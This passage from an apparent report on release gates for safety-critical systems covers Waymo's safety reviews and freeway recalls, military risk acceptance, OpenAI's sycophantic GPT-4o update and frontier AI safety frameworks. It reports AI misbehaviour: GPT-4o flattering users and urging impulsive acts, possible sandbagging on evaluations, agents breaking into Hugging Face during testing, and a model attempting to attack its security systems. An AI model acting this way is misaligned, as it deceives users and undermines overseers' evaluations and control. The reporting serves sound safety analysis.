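Waymo can keep old targets but has to reconfirm them before each round, so managers cannot choose them to fit the results.

The Board also sets the terms of the release. It can exclude conditions in which the software is less proven, such as dense fog. It decides how quickly the new version spreads through the fleet, how many miles the fleet may drive, and how the company divides them among its cities. For example, it can allow fewer miles in a city with heavier rain if the software has driven little in such conditions. As with the hospital's restricted release, a mileage cap limits the expected number of failures without making any single trip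 safer.

None of the twelve criteria formally outranks the others. Favarò and colleagues do not think anyone can yet combine such different risks into one number, so the committee and the Board use judgement to weigh them together. One failing indicator is seldom enough for a refusal, although single events have blocked entire deployments and restricted active ones.

This flexibility is defensible because the criteria can conflict. A car that stops whenever it sees a stray traffic cone would do well on obeying closures but badly on impeded progress, and stopping suddenly on a fast road is also dangerous. But without a blocking rule, nobody outside the company can name a test result that would certainly have stopped a release. The hospital network's rule is cruder, but a patient could read it and check whether the network followed it.

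The paper also leaves out the targets. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree first on what to measure and then on minimum benchmarks. Until then, a reader can see that Waymo has a procedure but cannot tell how demanding it is.

Everyone in the three tiers works for Waymo, though a team that neither developed nor ran the tests writes the safety case, a structured argument that the process keeps unreasonable risks off the road. Another internal reviewer checks that argument for bias. These people can question their colleagues' methods, but their employer earns money when the cars are in service.

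### What the crash record shows

On its public data page, Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. The rate of crashes with serious injuries was 95% lower. The figures include crashes that were another driver's fault.

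An independent study also found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than human drivers, though the difference was smaller. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

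Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 84% fewer in Austin. This does not necessarily conflict with the institute's results, because the institute counted all crashes serious enough to report to the police, with or without an injury, and its data end in 2024.

This is strong evidence that the versions Waymo released were, on average, safer than human drivers on city streets. Nobody could have had this evidence before the release. The 2016 RAND report calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show it was no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo has driven almost that far but does not report deaths separately, because it considers the mileage too low for statistical significance.

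Outsiders can learn much less from the record about how well the Board screens releases. If Waymo's engineers produced only good software, a Board that approved everything would have the same record as a strict one. To judge the Board, outsiders would need to know which release candidates it refused and why.

Most of the figures also pool every version of the software, so one bad release could go unnoticed. If a version no safer than human drivers had covered 5 million of the 271.3 million miles, it would have added about 15 injury crashes and lowered the overall reduction from 82% to 81%. Waymo leaves the judgement of whether its cars are "safe enough" to the review before each release, and does not present the data as proof that they are.

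### The freeway failures

Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, because the company has driven too few freeway miles for a separate result. Its cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo described the first incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

- **April 2026.** In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee, which reviews problems with cars in service, restricted freeway driving until staff had improved the handling of closures.
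- **18 May.** In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars passed between the cones and entered lanes where crews were working. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until engineers had found and addressed the causes.
- **June.** The Safety Board reviewed the problem on 1 June and asked for more information. A week later it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, which for Waymo meant updating their software. Freeway driving began again on 25 June.
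- **October and November.** Waymo's cars were in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department's spokesperson called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the new incidents followed the corrections Waymo had made after May. The department also cited a car that appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers holding back traffic.

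Waymo then took its driverless service off freeways in every state. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter quotes the company calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Later in November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over the closed lanes. It had no final repair, so the remedy for now is to keep the vehicles off freeways.

None of the autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not have changed the injury-crash rate. By that measure, a trip is safe even if the car drives past a road crew at speed, as long as it hits nobody. This is why Waymo's gate has a separate criterion for traffic rules, but that criterion did not prevent these failures and had not caught an earlier one. In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while its red lights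 were still flashing, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records.

The freeway incidents show that a known failure returned after a repair that Waymo considered good enough for service, but not where the process went wrong. The tests may not have resembled real closures, or the Board may have known that some risk remained and accepted it. Waymo's July filing on the first recall describes the software changes but gives no test results for them. Without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly, no one can calculate a failure rate or compare it with that of human drivers, who also enter construction zones by mistake.

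The incidents also show how a company restricting its own service differs from an authority doing so. In May, the Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving within a day. On 9 November, Waymo's cars were still driving on freeways after eight incidents in less than six weeks. Waymo may have restricted some roads in the meantime, but it was the state that ended the driverless freeway service in California.

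However, the state acted only after the failures, and its authority applies only within its borders. The department will lift the ban when Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, so the department too will probably depend on evidence the company produces.

### Higher risks need higher rank

The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, classifies each hazard as high, serious, medium or low risk, based on its severity and probability. The current edition, the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), does not list who may accept a risk but refers to a series of Defense Department instructions.

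Under the November 2013 version of those instructions, the manager of a weapons programme could accept medium and low risks. The executive above the programme manager had to approve a serious risk, and the head of acquisition for the programme's branch of the military had to approve a high risk. The right person had to accept each risk before the programme exposed anyone to it.

The standard also requires a representative of the people who will use the equipment to agree formally before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, according to the text quoted in AcqNotes' *Element 7 accept risk and document*. Waymo's paper describes no equivalent for passengers or road crews. In the hospital network, an emergency department nurse could represent the users, but patients bear most of the risk and would need their own representative.

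Requiring senior approval for serious risks can encourage managers to repair faults, since that may be easier than explaining the hazard to someone two levels up who did not build the system. But it also gives managers a reason to rate hazards too low. In the standard's matrix, a catastrophic hazard with a "remote" probability is a serious risk. If managers can justify rating the probability "improbable" instead, the risk becomes medium and they can accept it themselves.

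A higher rank doesn't guarantee independence either, since the head of acquisition is also responsible for getting equipment delivered. The standard also sets no maximum acceptable risk, so the right people can sign off on a high one. The hospital network is stricter in this respect because it treats some failures as blocking.

If accident reports or users' feedback show that a risk is higher than originally rated, the standard also requires someone to accept the revised risk. Under such a rule, the hospital's first approval would lapse if a pilot showed that nurses caught only a tenth of the wrong ranks instead of half. The network would then have to find someone senior enough to accept the new risk, or switch the software off.

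### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI overruled its own testers and released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The account that follows is the company's own, from *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI reviewed updates mainly by running the model on sets of test questions, having experienced staff talk to it, checking it for safety problems, and giving it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use. Only the safety checks could block a launch, and most of them concerned malicious users. OpenAI also measured deception and invented facts, but largely to track progress.

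The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had limited flattery.

OpenAI's updated model did well on the test questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery, but no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI had to choose between the favourable measurements and the testers' impression, and it launched the update because users had responded well.

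The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. If people give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings learns to flatter, and the flattery then improves its results in the test too. The testers' impression was vague, but they were judging more than whether they liked the answers.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. That night the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

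OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and changed its rules. It now treats problems such as deception, invented facts, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It also promised to block launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B test results look good. It was adding tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to announce even small updates with their known limitations.

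These commitments allow more kinds of evidence to stop a launch, but they leave open who can use that evidence. In its account, OpenAI attributes the original decision only to "we" and doesn't specify how many testers have to object under the new rules or who may overrule them. A company could follow all the new rules and still launch over the same objection, as long as someone had considered it first.

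### What makes a veto real

A veto is the power to block a release without being overruled. Waymo's methodology owners and OpenAI's testers could advise against a release, but neither company describes giving them a veto. The hospital network could give a patient-safety officer a veto, but whether she could use it would depend on her position and on what the network let her see.

She should not report to the executive responsible for the launch, and her pay should not depend on the launch date, because either would put her under pressure to meet the deadline. But she might refuse every release if people blame her for each death after one and never for the patients whom nurses misrank while the software waits. To prevent this, the network could ask her to estimate the harm of waiting as well, and let its board overrule her.

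Several layers of review are not independent if they all rely on the same information. Suppose three tiers each overlook 1 in 5 serious problems. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 problem in 125 gets past all three. But if the second and third tiers only read the first tier's report, they miss every problem it leaves out, and 1 in 5 still gets through. Waymo reduces this danger by giving senior leaders direct access to its technical experts. The hospital's officer would need the raw test results, the list of failures the vendor has already repaired, and the right to order a new test. Without these, she can base a refusal only on suspicion, and an executive with a favourable report will usually prevail.

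If the board overrules her, it should write down why before the launch. It has to answer her objection and state what result would prove her right. OpenAI's reason would have been that users liked the update. Anyone comparing that with the testers' concern could have noticed that nobody had measured what was bothering the testers. Staff can also use the written reason to decide what to watch for after the launch and when to withdraw the system.

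People who object to a release need protection even when they are wrong, because they often will be. Suppose 5 of every 100 updates have a serious problem that the usual tests miss. Testers sense something wrong with 4 of those 5, and also with 19 of the 95 good ones, and they object each time. Their 23 objections cover four-fifths of the dangerous updates, but only 4 of them, or about 17%, are right. A manager who judged testers by that percentage would conclude that they raise too many false alarms, and a tester who wanted a promotion would learn to keep quiet.

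With figures like these, an automatic veto for every tester would delay 19 good updates to stop 4 bad ones. That may be worthwhile if a delay lasts only a few days and a bad update could injure someone. A milder rule is that any objection pauses the launch until someone has designed and run a test for that concern. The network could also let staff take objections directly to the patient-safety officer, and record how many each release drew. A fall to zero could mean that the software has improved or that people have stopped speaking up.

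The power to stop a system also matters after launch, and it works only if there is something to go back to. OpenAI still had the previous version of GPT-4o, and Waymo could keep its cars on city streets. A hospital whose nurses have not ranked patients themselves for two years may be unable to switch the software off on a busy night, so the network would have to keep the nurses in practice. It could then let the senior nurse on any shift switch the software off without asking anyone, and require the patient-safety officer's approval to switch it back on.

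## How AI companies and governments gate frontier models

Like the hospital network, the developer of a frontier model has to worry that its system will do its job badly, but it also has to worry that the model will help someone design a virus or break into a power station's computers. Perhaps one user in a million wants that kind of help, so an average failure rate is a poor measure of the danger. Developers instead assess what the model could help that one user do, and they use the answer to decide which safeguards the model needs before release.

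### What a capability threshold measures

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve companies whose policies use such thresholds. Ideally, under each policy, if a measure of danger reaches a stated level, a measure of the safeguards has to reach a matching level, and the company pauses development or deployment if it can't meet that requirement.

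In a hypothetical test, 40 biology graduates answer questions that stand in for the steps of making a weapon, and 20 of them can use the model. If those without the model answer 20% correctly and those with it answer 60%, the model's uplift (what it adds to an attacker's existing ability) is 40 percentage points. A developer whose threshold was 30 points would then have to add safeguards, and red-teamers would try to get the same answers out of the protected model.

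Measured uplift depends on the baseline. Google measures uplift against people who have no generative AI. A company that instead used its rivals' latest models as the baseline could find that its own model adds almost nothing, and each rival could find the same. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry.

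A reassuring result may also mean that the testers did not elicit the model's full abilities, for example because they gave it only one attempt at each task. In a review of its first year under its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as keeping the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. A model might also deliberately underperform if it recognises the test. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers this possibility in its assessment of biological and chemical weapons.

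Models improve between tests, so a threshold needs a safety margin. Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each main threshold, to warn that a model may reach the main threshold before its next scheduled assessment. Anthropic's first policy called for a margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. By October 2024, the company had found that it could not predict that far ahead with confidence using its methods, and it was relying on rough predictions.

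Some thresholds are hard to test. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold related to automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that analysis no longer depended on that uncertain judgement.

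### Three company frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that sets out their thresholds.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
| What the company measures | Help with chemical and biological weapons, acceleration of AI research, harm from misaligned models | Help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyber attacks, AI self-improvement | Help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyber attacks, manipulation, acceleration of AI research and misalignment |
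| What crossing a threshold triggers | An assessment of the risk and the safeguards in a Risk Report | Safeguards before deployment at "High", and during development too at "Critical" | Safeguards, tighter security for the model files and a decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Who decides | Company leadership, while a trust can ask for an outside review | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal group | An internal governance body |
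| Room for exceptions | An appendix of commitments related to competitors | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Google can accept a remaining risk after its own review |

Anthropic's framework has changed the most. According to GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins with recommendations for the entire industry, then covers the company's own safety goals and its Risk Reports, which are meant to quantify the risk from all its deployed models. In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause even where the policy does not require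 it. This clarification is less useful to outsiders than the original promise because it does not commit Anthropic to anything they could accuse it of failing to do.

The policy has also gained some outside scrutiny. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic's description of these powers does not include a veto over releases.

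Anthropic (2026) lists four revisions between the rewrite and July. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) records new thresholds for AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons. Frequent revision lets a company correct a poorly chosen threshold, but also lets it move one that a model is about to cross. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of these revisions, so readers can at least see what changed and when.

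OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. A "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" model could open new ones. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations. AiNews reports that these can include a delay, but that leadership makes the final decision.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. It is unclear how many people now do this work.

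Google DeepMind has five "critical capability levels" for severe harm and, since April 2026, two lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) gives their definitions. One tracked level covers weapons, and the other covers a model's stealth and situational awareness. The April 2026 update also recommends stronger protection against theft by insiders and non-state attackers.

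One of Google's critical levels applies to a model that people have already used to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. A test before the model's first internal use cannot detect this, because the acceleration has not happened yet. Google would have to predict it, or find out after the model had contributed to its successors. The definition also leaves open how much acceleration is "substantial". Anthropic's threshold is more precise, since it describes AI that doubles the 2018–2024 rate of progress, but that rate is still difficult to measure.

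At Google DeepMind, an internal body must approve a written safety case before a broad release, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, praises the tracked levels but calls the governance section thin and outside accountability limited. The same criticism applies to the other two companies, because at all three, people who work for the developer decide whether the evidence is good enough.

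### What happened when a model crossed the top threshold

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical. Under the framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

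OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, a program that runs code from websites. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

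The framework required safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July during an evaluation. Astra was not involved. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical and began to monitor all use of the model with tools. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The run resumed ten days later.

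On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was rated Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model broadly two days later but initially limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). A Critical rating therefore delays a model's release and changes its conditions, but does not forbid it.

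Whether this was the right decision depends on the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker could make 20 independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 83%. The other safeguards therefore matter a lot, including programs that screen for misuse and staff who investigate suspicious accounts.

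In another evaluation, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's post does not give the number of tests, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on how often Astra would try such an attack.

The timing of OpenAI's safeguard requirements is also a weakness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds. In August 2026, the company was still defining security requirements for Astra and announced that it would need a broader approach than the existing framework. It had set the threshold in advance, but apparently not everything a model above it would need. People are more likely to misjudge whether safeguards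 are sufficient when they are also writing the requirements and waiting for the launch.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 paper by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the commitments in the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, taken from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, the researchers gave quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so that others could check the scoring.

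Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, which the researchers call the "peer ceiling".

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
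| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest for governance, perhaps because companies can copy governance practices from older industries, while nobody has worked out how to do some of the risk analysis. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors. A reader often could not tell who made the final decision or who could veto it.

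All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many of their thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most of the companies also scored close to zero on looking for risks outside the familiar categories, so a model could stay below every threshold and still have a dangerous ability that the company had not considered.

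The scores measure written commitments rather than safety, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The researchers scored whether a commitment was present without judging how good it was. The standard came from earlier work by some of the same researchers, and another group might have weighted the criteria differently. The ranking is also out of date for at least Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have since revised their frameworks. The peer ceiling is harder to dismiss because it contains only commitments that at least one competitor had already made.

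### Anthropic's decisions in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the general public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. The public evidence therefore gave some support for the restriction, though the review came two months after the decision.

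Restricting access gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get a similar tool. It also leaves out every organisation the company did not choose, such as a small hospital whose software has the same flaws as a bank's. And it relies on the selected users to keep their access secure.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) records that on 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with a fallback to a weaker model for some requests. The company thus went from limiting who could use the model to limiting what most users could do with it. This kind of gate operates on every request and may let a dangerous one through or divert a harmless one. Lowering one error rate usually raises the other.

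On 30 September, Google similarly withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's safety report describes a trusted-access programme called Fairwind.

Safeguards of this kind depend on misuse classifiers, programs that check requests and replies for signs of dangerous use. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans for four layers of protection around its models: controls on who gets access, classifiers that block a reply immediately, slower classifiers that review conversations afterwards, and a rapid response when someone finds a new way around the other layers.

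Anthropic has also tried to improve the red-teaming of those classifiers. It used to rely partly on a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding ways past the safeguards. By October 2026 it had built an automated system and compared the system's findings with those from bounties on the biological weapons classifiers between April and September. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the system met the company's goal of at least matching the combined findings of hundreds of participants, though Anthropic designed the test and judged the result itself.

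On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until the misuse classifiers improve. He said the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He also said Anthropic had limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

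The same announcement included a six-week delay to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of data. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining of its latest model from November to January and may postpone it again if safety work falls behind. Amodei attributed this delay to a higher general standard of safety, not to any particular incident or concern. Johnson's article treats the six weeks as a delay to the release of a model, which is a separate decision.

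Outsiders can see whether Anthropic ends its training delay early because the delay has a set end date. The release pause lasts until a condition is met, and Anthropic has not published a numerical threshold for the classifiers. If it resumes releases in February, nobody outside the company will know whether the classifiers improved or Anthropic decided to stop waiting.

Even so, the pause is evidence that an internal gate can stop a launch. Anthropic found a weakness in its safeguards and accepted a delay that Amodei called costly, shortly after its shares began trading. OpenAI faced a similar question about Astra three months earlier and decided its safeguards were good enough. Without the two companies' standards and full test results, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was stricter or had weaker classifiers.

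### Duties to publish, to undergo audits and to get permission

Governments can impose three kinds of duty on a developer. The first is to disclose its safety rules and serious incidents, which the public can then judge. The second is to let an outside auditor check whether it follows those rules. The third, and the only one that is a gate in the full sense, is to get someone else's approval before releasing a model.

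| Measure | Publication and reporting | Audit or outside testing | Permission before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety framework, with incident reports to the state within 15 days | Not required | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety framework, with incident reports to the state within 72 hours | Not required | Not required |
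| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Similar to the other two | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Not required |
| Federal executive order, June 2026 | None | Voluntary government access up to 30 days before release | Disclaimed |
| Commerce Department action, June 2026 | None | None | Required in effect for two models |

The New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California's law also protects whistleblowers and covers models a company uses only internally. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, although SaferAI's researchers note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

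Fining a company for breaking its own safety framework makes its promises more credible but also gives it a reason to promise less. A промise to "apply appropriate safeguards" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise not to release a model "if its classifiers miss more than 1% of dangerous requests." A law that enforces company frameworks therefore works better if it also specifies what they must contain.

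Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor can compare a company's records with its promises, which a reader of the published framework can't do. But annual audits are too infrequent to gate each release. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had reached version 5.2 by November, so an annual auditor would have examined at least some of those versions only after their release.

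The European Union has separate rules for frontier models. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary code of practice, under which they give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document that matches its practices to this code and to California's law.

### A federal gate without published rules

The June 2026 federal executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models for up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's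 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that these steps amount to licensing in practice.

That conclusion is reasonable, because a developer that has seen the government take a rival's models off the market for 19 days will probably treat a "voluntary" request as an order. Export controls are also an odd way to gate models for safety, since they are meant to control what reaches foreign countries and foreign nationals, not to establish whether a model is safe for its users.

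The action showed that the government can stop a model quickly, even after release, which none of the three state laws is designed to do. But a gate needs a known standard, and as of early November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Without that information, a developer can't prepare the right evidence, and the public can't tell whether officials blocked a dangerous model, made a mistake or had some other reason.

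### Whether outside testing should be mandatory

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that disclosed the November delays, proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would carry out the mandatory testing. Amodei would also let the government block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

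The best argument for mandatory testing is that each company otherwise judges its own model while its competitors judge theirs. Suppose five developers each have a dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding it is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases its model is 41%. The others' caution then achieves little, because an attacker needs only one model. A mandatory test would apply to all five, and a careful developer would no longer lose customers to a careless one.

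Outside testers can also learn things that a framework does not reveal. Anthropic has already given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture access similar to that of its employees. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The public could hardly have learned this from a system card. But a company that grants such access voluntarily can withdraw it, perhaps when the findings become embarrassing.

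Opponents can object that testing for dangerous abilities takes scarce experts and a lot of computing power, and that every week of testing delays a model's benefits, including help for people who defend computer networks. Amodei himself calls six weeks "substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A large developer can absorb the expense more easily than a small one, so the rules could protect companies like Anthropic from new competitors. New York's revenue threshold avoids part of this problem, but it would also exempt a small company with a very dangerous model. A capability threshold would be better, but someone has to test the model to know whether it applies.

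Secrecy is harder to resolve. A good test may need a version of the model without safeguards, details of how the classifiers work, and questions about weapons that nobody should publish. Each additional tester could leak these or have them stolen. But if testers keep everything confidential, the public has to trust them much as it has to trust companies now. Testers could publish the thresholds, the number of tests, the error rates and the decision while keeping the questions and attack methods private. Readers could then calculate an upper bound, which they could not do from OpenAI's account of its test of Astra's conduct.

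The third objection is that an official who can block a model can also use that power to favour a friendly company, punish a critical one or demand changes that have nothing to do with safety. The Commerce Department's action gives this objection some force, whatever the department's reasons, because outsiders have no published test to compare the action with. Like the hospital's patient-safety officer, officials may also refuse approval too often if people blame them only for what they approve.

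If one agency tests five dangerous models and its test has a blind spot, all five may pass. Separate companies are less likely to share the same blind spot. Licensing several testing organisations would reduce this risk, but if developers could choose and pay their own testers, the testers would have a reason to be lenient. An agency could instead assign the testers and charge developers a fee.

Much of the disagreement is about government power to block a release, and a law could require testing without granting that power. Developers would have to submit each new frontier model to outside testers and publish the main results before launch, but would still decide whether to release it. This would expose a company that released a model against the evidence, but would not stop one willing to accept the criticism. For harms as severe as a biological attack, criticism after the release may be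 too late. A government that wants the power to block releases could limit its own discretion by publishing its thresholds in advance, setting a deadline for its decision, giving written reasons and allowing an appeal to a court.

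## How deadlines and costs limit the gate

A clinician might need ten minutes to read a past case and decide whether the software ranked the patient correctly. At that pace, five full-time reviewers would need two and a half weeks (500 hours of work) to review 3,000 cases and 25 weeks (5,000 hours) to review 30,000. At $80 an hour, the larger test would cost $400,000, as much as the hospital network hopes to save in nurses' time in a year.

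By the rule of three, proving a limit ten times as strict takes ten times as many clean cases, and so ten times as much work. The network can save some hours by having reviewers skip every patient whom the software ranked as urgent, because it only needs to find urgent patients ranked as non-urgent. If the software ranks one patient in five as urgent, this saves 1,000 hours. The remaining 4,000 are still a lot to ask of emergency doctors, who also have patients to treat.

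### What waiting costs

Testing can also harm patients by delaying software that would make fewer mistakes than nurses do. Suppose nurses misrank 100 urgent patients a year and the software would misrank only 20. A year without the software then means 80 more misranked patients, and a 25-week delay means about 38 more.

But if the software's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, it would misrank 200 patients a year, 100 more than now. The same delay would spare about 48 patients. Before the test, the network does not know which of these two situations it is in.

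The length of the delay is partly the network's choice, because it decides how many reviewers to hire. Five reviewers would need about half a year to do the 5,000 hours of work, while twenty-five could do it in five weeks for the same wages. The delay would then harm about 8 patients instead of about 38.

### When to stop testing

A test is worth running only if its result could change the decision. Suppose that, on the evidence so far, the network would switch the software on. Another round of tests can then help only by exposing software that is worse than the nurses. The network should run that round as long as:

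chance that the software is bad × chance that the round exposes it × harm prevented > cost of the round + benefit lost while waiting

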